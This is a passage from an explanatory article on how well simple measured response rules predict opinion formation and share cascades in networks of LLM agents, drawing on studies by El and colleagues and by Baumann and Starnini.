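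Large groups agreed more reliably here, while in De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's experiments they stopped agreeing. Flint and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents can observe. If an agent sees everyone, the list it reads gets longer as the population grows, but an agent that meets one partner at a time reads the same kind of prompt at any population size.

### Ten thousand communities

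In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) tested predictions on agents that exchange arguments. They ran over 10,000 communities. In most, 32 agents discussed a mathematics problem or a political statement for eight rounds. Each agent had its own expertise or personality, and some contacts were labelled friendly and others unfriendly. In every message, an agent stated a position and one reason for it.

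Their rule for the probability that agent i supports a position in the next round can be written as

P = σ(g_i + a × F_i + b × U_i)

where F_i is the number of friendly contacts that now support the position minus the number that oppose it, and U_i is the same difference for unfriendly contacts. The number g_i represents the agent's own leaning, a and b are the weights it gives each kind of contact, and σ turns the total into a probability. El and colleagues estimated these numbers from what agents did in groups instead of questioning single agents in every situation. The study therefore tests whether a simple response rule carries over from some groups to others.

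The predictions were scored so that always guessing that an agent would keep its present position would get 50 percent. On new questions, the rule scored 75 to 86 percent for the next round and 61 to 77 percent for all eight rounds predicted from the opening positions.

After the researchers fitted the rule to random networks of GPT-4o mini agents, it also worked on square grids, triangular grids and networks in which a few underlying patterns fix who is friendly with whom. It scored 85 to 98 percent for the next round and 60 to 89 percent for whole runs. A mean-field version, in which each agent responds to the average of the whole community regardless of which agents can influence it, scored only 51 to 73 percent for the next round. On a mixed community of 32 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rule scored 80 to 82 percent for the next round, similar to its results on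 single-model groups.

The rule predicted overall results across many groups better than the outcome of any one group. Its estimates of how often groups would keep, lose or reverse their initial majority were off by an average of 3 percentage points in mathematics and 5 in politics. But when El and colleagues ran a group four times with the same agents, question and network, the runs often ended differently, and in those cases no forecast from the starting conditions could be right about all four.

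The fitted weights also show that agents responded to more than the number of contacts on each side. In mathematics, contacts with the correct answer had more influence than contacts with the wrong one, presumably because they gave better reasons.

### Thresholds and measured responses

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) is the most detailed test of what a measurement of a single agent must include to predict a group's behavior. It concerns cascades, in which agents share a post after seeing that some of their contacts have shared it.

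In Duncan Watts's 2002 threshold model, an agent adopts a behaviour once a certain fraction of its contacts has. If every agent's threshold is one quarter, an agent with four contacts needs one of them to adopt first, while an agent with 20 contacts needs five. A behaviour that starts with very few agents therefore spreads at first through agents with few contacts. Watts's condition for a large cascade is that each new adopter triggers, on average, more than one other agent that needs only one adopting contact.

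Baumann and Starnini measured the response instead of assuming a threshold. They told a small open model, Mistral 7B, that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a post, and said that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post. The model then answered yes or no on whether to share the post. The response f(m, k) is the fraction of yes answers in 200 queries. They measured it for 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries for each of four political posts.

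An agent's likelihood of sharing a post depended on its number of contacts as well as the fraction of them that had shared it. An agent with 2 of 10 contacts sharing shared the post at most 1 percent of the time. With 20 of 100 sharing, the same fraction, it shared the post 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. The fraction at which an agent became more likely than not to share fell from about 30 percent for agents with 20 contacts to about 10 percent for those with 152.

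Baumann and Starnini see this as agreeing with the weaker majority force in larger groups, but the match is only partial. A weaker majority force makes an agent more likely to join a small minority, but it can't move the halfway point, because an agent choosing between two equivalent options is undecided only at an even split.

### From the response to the cascade

The full simulations linked 1,000 agents in one of three kinds of network. Agents had an average of two contacts in the sparse random networks and five in the dense ones. In the hub network, most had three to five, but some had far more, up to 155. Some randomly chosen agents, the seeds, shared the post at the start. The others decided whether to share it each time another of their contacts did, with no memory of earlier decisions.

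Because agents get several chances to share, the probability that an agent has shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if an agent would share with probability 0.1 after one contact, 0.2 after two and 0.5 after three, the probability that it has shared after all three is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

The mean-field prediction then needs only one unknown, the probability q that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. If ρ is the fraction of seeds,

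q = ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σ_k q_k A(k, q)

Here q_k is the probability that the agent at the end of a link has k contacts. A(k, q) is the probability that this agent shares when each of its other k − 1 contacts has shared with probability q. Starting from q = 0 and recalculating q until it stops changing gives the solution.

Suppose that every agent has three contacts, and F is 0.2 for one sharing contact and 1 for two or more. A is then 2q(1 − q) × 0.2 + q². If a tenth of the agents are seeds, q settles at 0.19. Applying F to all three of each agent's contacts shows that about 25 percent of the network ends up sharing.

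The table gives the predicted fraction of seeds at which at least half the network shares the post. The first column of numbers shows how often an agent shares the post when one of its three contacts has shared it.

| Post | One of three contacts | Sparse random network | Dense random network | Hub network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 2% | Over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
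| "The police should be defunded." | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The first three posts spread most easily on the hub network and least easily on the sparse one, but the post about guns needs the fewest seeds on the sparse network. This is a joint effect of post and network, because the post changes the agents' response rule, and which network spreads it best depends on that rule. Watts's condition explains the exception. On the sparse network, each new sharer of the gun post brings in about 0.79 further agents that need only one sharing contact, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. Because 0.79 is close to 1, a few seeds are enough.

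The predictions closely matched the full simulations. Baumann and Starnini say this is expected, because their agents see only the post, m and k, and the measurement covers all three. But the post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted. Small errors in the measured response may be one reason, since a cascade magnifies them near its tipping point.

### What goes wrong without the number of contacts

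Baumann and Starnini then repeated these predictions using a response that depends only on the fraction of an agent's contacts that have shared. They obtained this response by averaging the measured responses over every number of contacts found in the network.

On the hub network, this average misrepresents most agents. Only 11 percent of agents have ten or more contacts, but they account for 94 percent of the average, because it weights each number of contacts equally, regardless of how many agents have it. For the post about limiting migration, the averaged agent becomes more likely than not to share once 20 percent of its contacts have shared it. Agents with three to five contacts, which make up most of the network, need 37 to 46 percent. The averaged response therefore predicts that seeding 1 percent of agents or fewer can set off a large cascade with any of the posts, when it actually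 takes between 4 and 13 percent.

The average can also underestimate how far a post spreads. For the gun post, it gives an agent a 45 percent chance of sharing when one of its three contacts has shared, instead of 82 percent. It therefore predicts no large cascade on the sparse network, but the post spread to most agents there.

Weighting the average by how many agents have each number of contacts reduced the mean error in predicted cascade size, over all posts and networks, from 14 to 9 percent of the agents. Weighting it instead by how often a link leads to each kind of agent reduced the error to 7.6 percent. Both methods made some individual predictions worse.

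Predictions based on responses measured in one large group were even less accurate. Suppose an agent has four contacts and one has shared. If a researcher matches the fraction and treats the agent like a member of a group of 155 in which a quarter have shared, the prediction is that every post spreads through every network, even from the smallest seed. If the researcher instead matches the number, one sharing contact out of 155, the prediction is almost no spread.

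### Why the network alone can't reveal the error

The average is less reliable when agents have unequal numbers of contacts. When every agent had seven contacts, the averaged response was exact. As the researchers rearranged the links to make the numbers more unequal, keeping the mean at seven, the error rose to between 17 and 30 percent of the agents, depending on the post.

But the error also depends on how agents respond to their contacts. If they responded only to the fraction of contacts that had shared, averaging would cause no error, however unequal the network was.

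When the error is small, it's approximately

error = Σ W(m, k) × D(m, k)

where D(m, k) is the difference between F calculated from the true response and F calculated from the averaged one. The weight W(m, k) is large for the situations that agents often meet during the cascade, and it's never negative. Whether the average predicts too much or too little spread therefore depends on the sign of D in those situations, which varies between posts.

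A single figure for how strongly the response depends on the number of contacts isn't enough to predict the error either. On the dense random network, this figure was almost identical for three of the posts, but their errors were 3.7, 7.3 and 11.3 percent of the agents. The figure measures how much a response differs from its average overall, regardless of whether it differs in situations that hardly ever occur or in situations that determine whether the post spreads.

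### What would break the method

Baumann and Starnini tested one small model with one prompt and four posts. Testing more models would require more measurements but would not undermine the method. A mixed group needs a separate response rule for each model, and El and colleagues' results with a mixed community suggest this can work.

Memory is a bigger problem, because the formula for F(m, k) assumes that each decision is independent of the last. Suppose an agent has three chances to share a post and a 50 percent probability of doing so each time. The probability that it shares the post at least once is 87.5 percent if the decisions are independent, but only 50 percent if it remembers its first decision and always repeats it. Flint and colleagues solved this problem for short memories by including them in the response rule. But each additional meeting that an agent remembers roughly quadruples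 the number of possible memories. An agent that remembers 20 meetings would have about 1.5 trillion possible memories, so researchers would have to find out which parts of the memory affect its choices.

If agents continue to train while they interact, the response rule measured at the start may no longer apply at the end, so researchers would also need to measure how experience changes it. None of these studies tests this, since even Flint and colleagues' agents run on a fixed model.

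A group can still be predicted when its network changes, if the changes don't depend on the agents. The response Baumann and Starnini measured works on any network of the kind they studied, as long as it covers the numbers of contacts that occur there. When agents choose their own contacts, as GPT-4o mini and the other models did in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiments, researchers would also have to measure how agents choose whom to follow.

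Free conversation is the hardest kind of interaction to include in these predictions because nobody can list every argument an agent might read, whereas Baumann and Starnini could list every situation their agents might face. El and colleagues reduced each message to the side it supported, and their predictions for whole runs were well above chance but far from reliable. In a version of Flint and colleagues' experiment where agents gave brief reasons for their choices, groups still developed biases that single agents lacked, and these biases still grew stronger with group size. This suggests that the general pattern holds when agents converse a little, but it doesn't show that responses measured without reasons can predict how a group behaves when its agents exchange reasons.

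Baumann and Starnini propose adding such influences to the measured response one at a time until the predicted group matches a full simulation. This comparison requires simulating the group, which the method was meant to avoid, and a small trial may not be enough. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, chance still affected whether copies of Qwen chose "Black" or "White" in groups of up to about 10,000.
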